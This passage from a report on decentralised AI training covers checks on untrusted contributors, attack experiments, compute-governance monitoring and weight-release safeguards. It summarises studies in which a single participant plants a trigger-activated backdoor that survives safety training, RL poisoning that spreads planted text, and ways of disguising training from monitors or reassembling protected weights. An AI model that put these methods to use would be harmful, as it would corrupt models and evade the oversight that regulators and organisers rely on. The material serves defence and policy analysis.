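If the network checks only a sample of the work, cheating can still be profitable unless providers who are caught lose enough money. One solution is to require a deposit. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) analyses a scheme in which a provider that fails a check loses a fraction of its deposit and cannot work again until it has topped the deposit up. A program on the blockchain applies the penalty automatically, so cheats cannot expect leniency.

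Suppose that a peer can save $100 by faking a job and that the validator checks one job in 20. Ignoring any lost future income, honesty pays only if the penalty is more than

$$\frac{\$100}{0.05} = \$2{,}000.$$

If the penalty is half the deposit, the deposit must be more than $4,000. That would keep out many people with a single graphics card, and an honest participant whose machine malfunctions could lose the money too.

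INTELLECT-2's network penalised and expelled contributors whose work failed a check. Such penalties deter people who are trying to make money, but they are less likely to deter someone willing to pay to corrupt the model. They have no effect on an attack that the checks do not detect.

### Checking the software

Pluralis-8B's Authorizer checked each machine's software before admitting it. This catches crude tampering before it can affect the run, without requiring the machine to repeat any work. But Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that Pluralis has no direct way to confirm that, after joining, a machine does the work it was admitted to do.

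Pluralis instead monitored the run indirectly, using a separate program that compared the machines in the network with the admission records and flagged progress reports from machines not authorized to send them. These checks can reveal an intruder or a missing machine, but not whether an admitted machine is calculating correctly.

### Experiments with hostile participants

Researchers have attacked small training runs under controlled conditions to see how much damage a minority of participants can do. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (*SENTINEL*, 2026) tried to disrupt pre-training. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (*Hail to the Thief*, 2025) attacked reinforcement learning, and Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, 2026) planted a backdoor during fine-tuning.

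| Experiment | Hostile share | Result without a defence | Result with a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pre-training** (Dolatabadi and colleagues) | 25% of the machines at each stage | Loss rose from 3.8 to as much as 11.8 | Loss between 3.8 and 4.0 |
| **Reinforcement learning** (Blagoev and colleagues) | 25% of participants | Planted content in up to 100% of honest models' answers | Two of four attacks stopped completely |
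| **Fine-tuning** (Ersoy and colleagues) | One participant, holding a quarter of the layers | Safe answers fell from 80% to 6% when the trigger was present | No defence tested |

Dolatabadi's team at Pluralis split a 0.6-billion-parameter model into stages, as in Agora. Their defence, SENTINEL, places trusted machines between the stages to keep a running average of the signals passing through and ban any worker whose signals repeatedly stray too far from it. Without the defence, the worst attack left the model no better than picking tokens uniformly at random from 128,000 possibilities.

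SENTINEL prevented nearly all of the damage. It completely missed four of the 12 kinds of tampering with the backward signals, which carry the corrections, but those four raised the loss by less than 0.2. In a harder test, 37.5 per cent of the workers at each stage were hostile and used a mixture of attacks. SENTINEL caught about nine in ten of these attackers, and the loss stayed within about 0.01 of a run without attackers. But between 8 and 18 per cent of the workers it flagged were honest. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it caught only 69 per cent of the attackers, though the loss was only 0.05 higher than normal.

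These results depend on conditions that an open network may not meet. Most workers at every stage must be honest, trusted participants must run the first and last stages, and the run must begin with a period free of attackers. The experiments also tested only attacks meant to disrupt training. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that undetected attackers can alter the course of training only slightly, which limits how much they can worsen the loss but does not rule out backdoors.

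In the fine-tuning experiment, the attacker held one of four equal parts of a 1-billion-parameter model and never saw the text going in or coming out. The model learned its intended subject, finance, almost as well as without the attack, and its loss on test data barely changed. But when a harmful request contained the trigger, the model gave an unsafe answer 94 per cent of the time. After Ersoy and colleagues gave the model further safety training, the backdoor still worked in about 60 per cent of cases.

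Contributors to Pluralis-8B also held only middle stages, but the attack would have been harder there. Nobody else in the experiment had a copy of the attacker's stage, whereas in Pluralis-8B an attacker's machine would have been one of about 16 averaging their weights at the same stage, four of them Pluralis's own. The experiment also started from a finished model that the attacker could study in advance, while Pluralis-8B was being trained from scratch. These differences would probably weaken a backdoor, but neither experiment tested that.

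Reinforcement learning has a different weakness, because the scoring program typically rewards an answer for its correct format and final result, but training reinforces everything in the answer, including anything else its author added. Blagoev and colleagues tested four attacks by running four models of 1.5 billion parameters together, one of them hostile. In the first attack, an irrelevant phrase spread to nearly all of the honest models' answers within about 40 rounds. In the next two, a false piece of arithmetic spread to about 90 per cent of answers and unwanted outside code spread to more than half. The fourth more than doubled the length of the answers, which would make the model more expensive to run.

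One defence checked whether the shared model could plausibly have written each word. It stopped the phrase and the outside code, but not the false arithmetic or the long answers. The other used a separate, larger model to judge every answer. It also stopped the phrase and the code, and the honest models eventually unlearned the false arithmetic, but the answers still became longer. This larger model rejected about a quarter of good answers. None of the attackers tried to evade the defences, so attackers who do might succeed more often.

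INTELLECT-2's check for plausible words resembles the first defence, and its organisers also required contributors to use the specified model. These precautions should make it harder to insert text from other sources, but the experiments suggest they would be less effective against text that the model might have written itself.

### What a passed check proves

The checks support different conclusions about a contribution:

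| Check | What a pass shows |
|---|---|
| **Gauntlet** | The peer's tested updates helped on sampled text, and it probably trained on its assigned portion |
| **Verde** | The result matches the specified program, if at least one provider was honest |
| **TOPLOC** | The fingerprints match what the specified model produces for that text |
| **Authorizer** | The machine had an approved copy of the software when it joined |
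| **SENTINEL** | The signals between stages stayed within their normal range |

All five concern the work that went into the model, but a model can still be unsafe when every participant has done exactly what the organiser asked. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites earlier studies in which poisoning a small fraction of the pre-training text planted behaviour that survived later fine-tuning. An outsider could do this by putting material on the web and waiting for somebody to collect it. Nearly all of Covenant-72B's training text came from DCLM, a public collection of web pages. If DCLM had contained poisoned text, honest peers could have trained a backdoor into the model, and even a perfect check of their computations would have found no error.

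A model may have abilities that people can misuse even if its training data is clean and its participants are honest. An organiser therefore has to check the contributions, examine the training text and test the finished model. Passing those tests does not rule out a trigger that nobody thought to try.

Good records help if someone finds a problem later. Covenant-72B's peers uploaded their updates to storage that recorded the time and linked each update to an ID, so an investigator could look for the source if someone had kept the files. Undoing the damage would be harder because every later update builds on the earlier ones. The organiser might have to return to a copy of the model saved before the attack and repeat all the training since then.

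## Detecting and monitoring training runs

An organiser can check contributions only within its own run, but a government first has to find out that a run exists and how big it is. For years this was fairly easy, because large runs took place in large buildings.

### Why oversight has relied on large sites

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons why governments can regulate AI through computing power, or compute. Compute is detectable, because big clusters take up space and use a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to supply a chip, whereas anyone can use a published algorithm. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and hours. And only a few companies make the best chips. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* adds that an advanced model takes tens of thousands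 of chips to train, too many to buy or use without attracting attention.

Regulators have rarely measured compute themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures reported by developers, and that none has set up an independent technical way to check them. Large sites have at least allowed a rough check, because a company would struggle to hide training at a new campus that used as much electricity as a city.

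Decentralised training weakens detectability more than the other properties. Covenant-72B had room for 160 chips in up to 20 places, none of which would have stood out from the air or on an electricity bill. The number of owners also grows from one to dozens or hundreds. Counting becomes harder because the records are scattered, although the total amount of computing does not shrink. The supply of chips changes least. According to Ansari, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make advanced chips in 2023, and a training network depends on them as much as a large company does.

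### Open networks and covert operations

Arguments about detection often conflate open networks, which invite strangers to join, with covert operations, in which one developer secretly spreads a training run across many sites that it owns or rents. Both can use the same low-communication methods, but they leave different evidence.

An open network has to advertise to attract participants. Covenant-72B's peers registered on a public ledger and put their updates in storage that other peers could read, while Covenant AI published progress reports. A regulator could have noticed the run just by reading the announcements. Epoch AI was able to estimate the network's speed in December 2025, while the run was still under way. Large AI companies seldom reveal that much about a run in progress.

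Those records do not show who the participants are or what they do with their copies of the weights. If a peer leaves with a half-trained model and continues training it privately, the records do not cover that training.

A covert developer announces nothing, but one organisation still has to obtain the chips, pay the bills and employ the engineers.

| Evidence | Open network | Covert operation |
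|---|---|---|
| **Announcements, code, public ledgers** | Plentiful | None |
| **Chip purchases** | Many small ones, each unremarkable | Large in total, perhaps through several companies |
| **Cloud rental records** | Scattered among unrelated customers | Useful if investigators can link the accounts |
| **Electricity use** | Little at any one site | Noticeable if the sites are large |
| **Insiders** | Few secrets to reveal | Staff who know the purpose |

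An invitation-only group would leave fewer public records than Covenant-72B, but more people would know about it than about one company's secret project.

### Compute structuring

Compute structuring means splitting or altering computing work so that no part of it triggers a reporting or oversight rule. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares it to breaking up a large bank transfer to avoid money-laundering checks. A developer might divide a training run into successive stages, spread it over several cloud companies at once, or disguise it as another kind of work.

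Seferis and Fist argue that cloud companies could detect all three, given five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of a frontier model.
- These companies can record each job's hardware, duration, network traffic and energy use without reading the customer's code or data.
- They verify who their customers are.
- They report large jobs to one another or to a central body, using customer codes in place of names.
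- A developer wants to finish within about 18 months, because a model that takes three years or more will be out of date.

The proposed method has two steps. A cloud company first compares each job's total operations, operations per second and connection speed between machines with set limits. It classifies a job that exceeds all three limits as training, and one that exceeds only some as "potentially training". It then adds up each customer's suspicious jobs, including jobs that follow one another and jobs that run at the same time while exchanging a lot of data. If the combined total operations or operations per second exceed the limit, someone inspects the customer. Seferis and Fist argue that customers will not evade this method by disguising their jobs, because they can add fake activity but cannot remove the computing that training needs.

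The paper reports no error rates because the method was not tested on real or simulated jobs. It treats false alarms as preferable to missed runs, and predicts that the burden of false alarms will be tolerable because few customers can afford to train a frontier model.

Some of the assumptions already look doubtful. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that companies only partly share reports today, and that a full system would need the United States, the EU and China to cooperate. The assumption of fewer than ten hosts may hold for frontier models, but INTELLECT-1 alone used hardware from 30 providers, and many of Pluralis-8B's contributors used consumer cards.

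The method would also have ignored a run as small as Covenant-72B. Seferis and Fist want a speed limit low enough that a frontier model would take at least three years. For a model of $10^{26}$ FLOP, that is

$$\frac{10^{26}}{9.5 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds}} \approx 10^{18} \text{ FLOP per second},$$

about 15 times the speed of Covenant-72B's whole network. Even if every peer had rented from a participating cloud company, and the companies had correctly linked all the rentals, the run would not have led to an inspection. This is deliberate, since the method is meant for frontier models, but it means that the method offers no protection against a smaller model with one dangerous speciality.

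Seferis and Fist note that the method fails when training sites exchange almost no data. They judged this unlikely at the frontier, partly because the experiments they cite had trained models of at most about a billion parameters. Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters, has since been trained with each peer's uploads cut about 4,400-fold. Seferis and Fist expect traffic to remain noticeable after a reduction of a thousandfold or more, but nobody has tested this on a cloud company's real traffic. If the exchange became too small to notice, they think regulators might need chips that can attest to the work they perform. Ansari cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, so regulators could not count on it before the early 2030s.

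*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) considers large covert training runs feasible and recommends chip registries, whistleblowing and limits on unregistered hardware in response.

### What each tool can see

No single tool covers both an open network and a covert operation, and most were designed with data centres in mind.

| Tool | What it shows | Readiness | Privacy cost | Reaches a home computer? |
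|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Customer checks** | Who rents chips | Partly in use | Identity and ownership records | No |
| **Workload monitoring** | Whether chips are probably training | Usable where operators cooperate | Patterns of use, without data or weights | Possible, but most proposals leave it out |
| **Chip registries** | Who owns which chips | Feasible soon | Ownership records | Only if they cover consumer cards |
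| **Location verification** | Roughly where a chip is | In use on some data-centre chips | Whereabouts of equipment | Not at present |
| **Inspections** | What is at a known site | Usable now | Access to premises and perhaps trade secrets | Only by entering the home |
| **Whistleblower rewards** | Purpose and hidden links | Need a law but no new technology | Reports on colleagues, some of them false | Only if somebody knows and reports it |

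### Customer checks

Banks must identify their customers, and many proposals would extend that duty to companies that rent out chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggests that cloud companies could keep records, verify what customers do and cut off those who break the rules. Ansari describes a version where a company counts each customer's chip-hours and issues a warning as the total approaches a threshold, without seeing the customer's code or data. A customer could still divide its work among several companies, so the count is reliable only if the companies compare records.

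American law requires some of this indirectly. Under the November 2026 export rule, suppliers of advanced chips to foreign data centres are expected to keep records of how those centres check their customers, including who owns them, according to National Law Review. The checks are meant to find companies from China and other restricted countries, so an American or French group training a dangerous model would pass. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes a proposed Cloud Security Act that would let cloud companies report to the Commerce Department any suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. Voluntary reports would help with obvious cases, but a company that doesn't look for misuse would have nothing to report.

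Other countries and the chipmakers are also adding checks. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers* says Nvidia has indicated it will not sell to customers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies.

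In an open network, these checks could identify a peer that rents its machines, even if the organiser knows only the peer's blockchain ID, but they would reveal nothing about a peer that owns its hardware.

### Workload monitoring

Knowing who rents a chip does not reveal what they use it for. Training has physical effects that other computing work usually lacks, and researchers have measured how well those effects can be used to detect training.

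Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia's chips already produce, such as temperature, power and memory use, to distinguish training from other jobs. Their program was 98.2 per cent accurate on nine models of graphics chip, with a false-positive rate of 3.06 per cent. When they tested it on the hardest kinds of disguised training, which were new to it, accuracy fell to between 43 per cent, which is worse than random guessing, and 87 per cent.

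Even the good result would produce many false alarms. Suppose a cloud company checks 10,000 jobs, ten of which are training that customers have passed off as something else. It would wrongly flag about

$$9{,}990 \times 0.0306 \approx 306$$

innocent jobs. If it also caught all ten disguised ones, 97 per cent of its alarms would still be false. A flag can justify asking the customer a question, but not cutting off the service.

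The readings contain no text, code or weights, so the loss of privacy is modest, although they reveal when a customer is busy and how hard its machines are working. Their reliability also depends on who controls the machines. A cloud company can read its own chips, but a developer that owns its hardware could falsify the readings unless the chips were built to prevent it.

An electricity meter outside the operator's control avoids that problem. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method that detects training from the regular rise and fall in power as chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. In simulations, the method caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised training in five-minute observations, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The paper also tests eight ways of hiding training. The most effective one hid training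 in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small experiments, hiding training this way also took roughly two to nearly four times as much computing to produce an equally good model.

This is encouraging for inspectors, but a major limitation is that the power data was modelled, not measured at a real data centre. Some other workloads also produce a similar rhythm and would be flagged as training. The meter shows that a site is training but not which other sites it is working with, so an investigator would still need other records to add up the parts of a structured run.

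Neither method is designed for home computers. Rahman and Tajdari tested their program on a laptop and on desktop graphics cards, but only to see whether it worked on different hardware. They note that proposals for AI oversight generally exclude consumer machines. Monitoring those machines would require installing reporting software on computers that people use mostly for games and other private purposes.

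### Chip registries and location verification

A chip registry would give every advanced chip an identity and record its owners from manufacture to destruction. Ansari rates this as feasible in the near term because few factories make the chips. A registry could help detect a covert operation by revealing that one company had accumulated far more hardware than its declared business needed. It would be less useful for detecting an open network, whose participants each own a small and plausible number of chips. To cover the consumer cards that Pluralis-8B mostly used, the registry would have to list private households as well as data-centre equipment.

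A registry entry becomes wrong when someone moves or resells a chip without saying so. Location verification addresses this by timing messages. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, then measures how long the reply takes. Signals in fibre-optic cable cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most

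$$\frac{10 \times 200}{2} = 1{,}000 \text{ kilometres}$$

of cable away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

Nvidia already has software, Fleet Intelligence, that can track the location of its AI chips. Customers install it themselves, and Nvidia does not automatically receive everyone's location data (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). The foreign cloud companies that will have to use it are "neoclouds", newer businesses that specialise in AI chips (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not announced penalties for companies that refuse,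 and that the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is probably no more than a few per cent of the world's AI chips, based on Epoch AI's 2025 count.

The proposed Chip Security Act could extend tracking much further. It would accept inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment, but its decision to require Fleet Intelligence supports Foster's account, at least for the milder options. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs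 on Nvidia* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century.

Chip location tracking was designed to catch smugglers. It would help much less with detecting covert training runs, because a chip can take part in one while staying at the location its owner declared.

### Inspections and whistleblowers

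Inspectors can compare the chips at a site with a registry, fit meters and question staff. Ansari rates inspections as usable now, but they take a lot of labour and show only what is happening on the day of the visit. Inspectors also need an address, which for a covert operation they usually have only after some other tool has raised suspicion. For an open network, visiting hundreds of small participants would achieve little more than visiting the organiser.

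Insiders can report what no sensor detects, such as the fact that five apparently unrelated companies are training one model. A reward could persuade some of them to accept the risk to their careers. The chance of a leak rises quickly with the number of people who know. If each of 50 employees had a 2 per cent chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so is

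$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%.$$

The 2 per cent is invented, and loyal or frightened employees may all stay silent. Kimpson and colleagues point out that relying on personnel means having to trust them. If no law requires a developer to declare a run, an employee who reveals a secret one has not exposed an offence, so there is nothing to reward.

None of the six tools reliably covers someone training at home, but at present this matters less than it might seem. Consumer machines supplied only part of the small amount of computing power used for Pluralis-8B, while each peer in Covenant-72B was expected to have eight data-centre chips, which customer checks or location tracking could cover. A regulator could also have approached the company in charge of either run. A large network of home computers with no organiser would escape nearly all of these tools, though its public recruitment would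 still reveal it.

### Whether compute can be governed at all

Some critics think regulators are measuring the wrong thing. The policy writer Dean Ball argued in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (2024) that no compute threshold stays appropriate for long. Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold eventually covers small companies. If lawmakers raise it, they miss small models that have caught up with older large ones. Ball gave the example of models with 8 billion parameters that matched the original GPT-4 on important tests 18 months after its release. Rules that require customer checks only above a threshold have a further flaw, because anyone who wants to avoid the checks knows how small to make each piece of the work.

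Ball was unsure how far decentralised training would go. In 2024 it was unclear whether data centres with different owners, or chips of different types, could train a model together. INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B have since shown that they can, though at a tiny fraction of frontier scale.

The political scientist Milton Mueller, whose scepticism Ansari also discusses, objects to the whole approach. He regards AI as an outgrowth of ordinary distributed computing, so in his view governing it would mean controlling computers, networks, data and software in general. This objection is strong against monitoring home computers but weaker against rules for data-centre chips, which are specialised, expensive and made in very few places.

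In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz reply that only about a dozen companies own data centres that could supply enough computing for a frontier model, even across many sites. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies already know which customers rent large amounts of computing. If the cloud companies shared that information, a customer could not easily hide by renting from several of them. Secret sites would also need fibre-optic connections, which are hard to lay unnoticed.

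Heim and Pilz are more persuasive about frontier models, but their reply does not answer Ball's point about efficiency. A regulator who watched only the dozen largest compute owners might miss a run as small as the one Magic used to match a leading open-weight model. Compute is therefore more useful for deciding which developers to question than for deciding which models are safe. EU rules partly account for this by letting the Commission designate models below the compute threshold.

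Transformer adds that reinforcement learning may weaken the case for monitoring, because it relies less on large sites and new cables. Most of INTELLECT-2's computing went into generating answers, which is the same work a chip does when it runs a finished chatbot. A monitor that correctly distinguished training from ordinary use would therefore have classed most of the run as ordinary use. Only Prime Intellect's own machines, which updated the weights, would have looked like training.

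## Deciding whether and how to release the weights

A company that trains a model in its own data centre can test the finished model for weeks before deciding who gets it. If the tests go badly, it can keep the weights, and nobody else has a copy. The organiser of an open network has that choice only if the training run is designed to preserve it.

### Participants who already have a copy

In Covenant-72B, every peer held a full copy of the model and updated it at the end of each round, about every 21 minutes. Pre-training took 6,190 rounds, so peers received thousands of versions. Covenant AI could have used a safety test on the finished model to decide whether to publish it, but the peers in the last round would have had the weights either way. Covenant AI did not know who they were, so it could not have made them delete their copies.

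Covenant AI had more control over the release of the chat version, much like an ordinary laboratory. Lidin and colleagues fine-tuned the model outside the network, on 14.8 billion tokens of conversations and worked tasks, so no peer had the result until they published it. Withholding it would have achieved little, though, because a peer with the base model and a few suitable machines could have done similar fine-tuning.

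INTELLECT-2's contributors also received full copies. Pluralis-8B's had only slices, so Pluralis could still test the finished model and keep it private.

### Five decisions and who takes them

When peers have full copies, most of the useful decisions come before training starts. The table lists them in the order an organiser would face them.

| Decision | When to take it | Who could take it in Covenant-72B | Who could take it in Pluralis-8B |
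|---|---|---|---|
| **Filter the training text** | Before the first round | Covenant AI | Pluralis |
| **Test intermediate versions** | Before training, with a schedule | Covenant AI or any peer | Pluralis |
| **Agree on results that halt the run** | Before the first round | Covenant AI | Pluralis |
| **Choose a licence** | Before anyone receives weights | Covenant AI | Pluralis |
| **Release in stages** | Before publication | Covenant AI, if no peer leaks the model | Pluralis |

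A network with no organiser would need its founding participants to agree on all five and build what they could into the software. For example, the software could block a new round until it receives a signed test result, but somebody would still have to run the test and hold the signing key.

If peers have the weights, the run has to halt while the model is still safe enough to give away. Suppose that a test takes a day. At 1,270 seconds a round, Covenant-72B's network would have completed

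$$\frac{86{,}400}{1{,}270} \approx 68$$

more rounds before the result arrived, and the peers would have had a later model than the one under test. Abilities can also rise quickly. For the last 90 rounds, or about 32 hours, Covenant AI switched to higher-quality text, and the model's MMLU score rose from 62.5 to 67.1. Those rounds covered little more than 1 per cent of the training text. An organiser should therefore set the halting point well below the level it fears, and pause the run for tests before any planned change in the text.

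Licences and staged releases depend more on cooperation. A stricter licence than Covenant-72B's might restrain a company with a reputation to protect, but it would be hard to enforce against an unknown peer. In a staged release, a developer might first give the model to selected testers, then offer it through a website, and publish the weights only if nothing goes wrong. A single peer can end this process on the first day by uploading a copy of the weights.

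### What the networks tested

The published results for these runs mostly concern the models' abilities. Lidin and colleagues report seven benchmarks for Covenant-72B and 13 for its chat version, covering areas such as science, common sense, mathematics and following instructions. None is designed to measure whether the model refuses harmful requests or could help someone make a weapon. Avraham and colleagues judge Pluralis-8B mainly by its training loss, because they wanted to show that the system works rather than to produce a leading model. The run's public dashboard also showed scores on standard benchmarks.

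The main results for INTELLECT-2 are also about ability. Nous Research did measure refusals in Hermes 4.3, but it counted fewer refusals as better.

The lack of safety results has probably done little harm for models this far behind the frontier. But an organiser looking for a working procedure to copy, one that tests for dangerous abilities at fixed points and includes an agreed response to a bad score, will not find it in these results.

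### Filtering the training text

Developers usually add safeguards after pre-training by teaching the finished model to refuse harmful requests. In a network where everyone has the weights, a peer can keep a copy from an earlier round that lacks these safeguards. Filtering the training data is the one safeguard that all copies share, because no version learns from the documents that the organiser removes before training.

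*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering still works after an attacker fine-tunes the model. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Most of the text came from DCLM, the public collection that also supplied nearly all of Covenant-72B's training text. They measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons.

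Their filter has two steps. A program first counts how many words in each document appear on a list of suspect terms, such as "pathogen", and keeps any document with fewer than two. A small language model then judges the rest. For the main training text, the researchers used a stricter filter that skipped the second step and dropped every document with two or more suspect terms, 8.4 per cent of the total. The models' scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

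The attack was 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Attackers can undo most earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. The filtered models withstood all 10,000, more than ten times as many as models with the best safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal signals when it processes dangerous material. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly disabled circuit breaking, but the filtered models learned nothing dangerous from those articles.

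Filtering would have been cheap for Covenant AI. The two-step filter used 0.83 per cent as much computing as training the model. The work depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model, so for 72 billion parameters the share would be about

$$0.83\% \times \frac{6.9}{72} \approx 0.08\%.$$

Running ten thousand steps is not difficult in itself. The attack took 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost about $100 at $3 per chip-hour, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more. They think finding good text would be harder. The attack used documents collected for WMDP, which cost more than $200,000 to build, including its test questions. Text with real weapons knowledge would be harder to assemble, and it is unknown how much of it an attacker would need.

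An attacker can also get round the filter by giving the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. The loophole is limited, since someone who has found the right paper can also read it without a model.

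Filtering seems to work for precise facts that appear in relatively few documents, but it does not reliably change what a model is willing to do. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed, and found them not consistently harder to corrupt than unfiltered ones. Filtering would probably also do little against cyberattacks, because the skills overlap heavily with ordinary programming. An attempt to go further by training models on false biology documents failed, and often raised their scores on the dangerous subject.

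The results come from small models that were weak for their size and had no conversational training. They also rest on multiple-choice questions, which a model can sometimes answer without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the original WMDP-Bio test, so the researchers removed questions that other models could guess. No one has yet tested whether the protection holds in a model the size of Covenant-72B.

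Open participation also makes data filtering less reliable, because a peer could secretly train on documents the organiser has filtered out. Covenant-72B's validator checked whether an update improved the model on the assigned text, so an update that also taught it some virology might have passed. A single peer supplied only about a seventeenth of each combined update, which would weaken the effect, but the peer could repeat it for months.

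### Parts that do not fit together

The other approach is to ensure that no participant ever has the whole model. Splitting it into stages, as Agora does, helps, but a participant could gradually collect every stage by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new IDs. Pluralis prevented this in Pluralis-8B by keeping the first and last stages on its own machines. A network that lets strangers run every stage needs some other defence.

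Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2025), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, propose changing the stages continually, so that copies from different times do not work together. The researchers all work at Pluralis. A toy model with two stages shows the idea. The first stage multiplies its input by 3 and the second by 4, so the whole model multiplies by 12. The first machine picks a random number, say 2, multiplies its weight by it, and sends it to the second machine, which divides by it. The weights are now 6 and 2, and the model still multiplies by 12. Later they do the same with 5, which makes the weights 30 and 0.4. A participant who copied the first stage before this change and the second stage after it has

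$$6 \times 0.4 = 2.4,$$

and the copied model gives wrong answers.

A real stage contains matrices (grids of numbers), so the random number becomes a random matrix $T$ that has an inverse:

$$V_i \leftarrow V_i\,T, \qquad U_{i+1} \leftarrow T^{-1}\,U_{i+1}$$

Here $V_i$ denotes the last weights of stage $i$, and $U_{i+1}$ the first weights of the next stage. $T$ and $T^{-1}$ cancel, so the model's output stays the same. Both machines then delete $T$. To combine stages from different times, an attacker would need the product of all the matrices used in between. For a model with a billion parameters, each matrix has about 4 million entries.

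A participant sees the matrices used while it is in the network, which would let it match stages that are one change apart. Newcomers therefore have to wait for two changes before they start work. If the network changes the weights every 30 seconds, they wait one minute.

### How far the tests went

Long and colleagues applied 10,000 changes to the weights of two finished models, with about 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters. At 32 bits per weight, perplexity moved by less than 0.01. At 16 bits, rounding errors built up and made the models useless unless each machine kept a more precise copy on disk. Changing the weights every 30 seconds added about 3 per cent to response times and 10 per cent to memory use.

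They also trained three sizes of GPT-2, a model design from 2019, on 1.9 billion tokens each. With the most suitable kind of random matrix, the final loss was within 0.01 of the loss from ordinary training. All these experiments simulated the network on a single machine, so they did not test slow connections or attacks that exploit the timing of messages.

Pluralis-8B could not have used the method as it stands, for two reasons. First, its optimiser, AdamW, keeps a running average of squared corrections. Squaring removes the plus and minus signs, so the machines cannot convert that average to match the changed weights. Long and colleagues avoided this problem by using a different optimiser, Muon. Second, contributors who join Agora start from a saved copy of a stage, and that copy may be hundreds of steps old. If the weights had changed since it was saved, a newcomer would need matrices that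 the other machines had already deleted.

In the main attack experiment, the attacker had every layer of a 1-billion-parameter model, but the layers came from different points in training. The assembled model performed about as badly as one with random weights. Retraining it to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60 per cent of the computing needed to reach that level from scratch, and retraining it to 17 took about 80 per cent.

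This protects an expensive model much better than a cheap one. If the 60 per cent figure also held for Pluralis-8B, and the attacker's chips worked as fast as Covenant-72B's, retraining would take

$$\frac{0.6 \times (3.1 \times 10^{22})}{5 \times 10^{14}} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds}$$

of chip time, or about 10,000 chip-hours. At $3 an hour, that is about $31,000. For a model that cost $100 million in computing, the same percentage would be $60 million.

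An attacker who sees the signals between two stages for the same input at two different times could calculate the missing matrix directly. Long and colleagues consider this impractical because the network sends inputs along random routes and can check for faked signals. That argument is weaker once training ends and the model opens to the public, because a participant who is also a user could send the same long prompt repeatedly until it passed through the right machines at both times. The paper has no experiment on this.

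### What collusion would do

Changing the weights gives no protection against a group that holds every stage at once, because stages from the same moment fit together. Long and colleagues assume that most participants are honest and that no group has anywhere near enough machines to do this. They also derive the odds for a group that receives stages at random. If $p$ is the group's share of the machines, $R$ the number of copies of each stage and $S$ the number of stages, the chance of getting every stage within three consecutive changes is

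$$\left[1-(1-p)^{3R}\right]^{S}.$$

For a model with 50 stages and ten copies of each, a group with 1 per cent of the machines has a chance of about $6 \times 10^{-30}$ of succeeding on each attempt, which stays negligible over millions of attempts. With 10 per cent of the machines, the chance rises to 11 per cent per attempt, so the group would soon succeed even if all the other machines were honest.

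The formula overstates the danger in one way, because it assumes the network reassigns every machine at each change. In the proposed design, machines keep their stages, so a group gets far fewer attempts. The network could also put all of one participant's machines on the same stage, but it would have to know which IDs belong to the same person.

The method also does not prevent an operator with machines on every stage, as Pluralis had, from obtaining the whole model. Whether "no one has the whole model" is true depends on who runs the machines, which the random matrices do not control.

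### Controlled access or outside inspection

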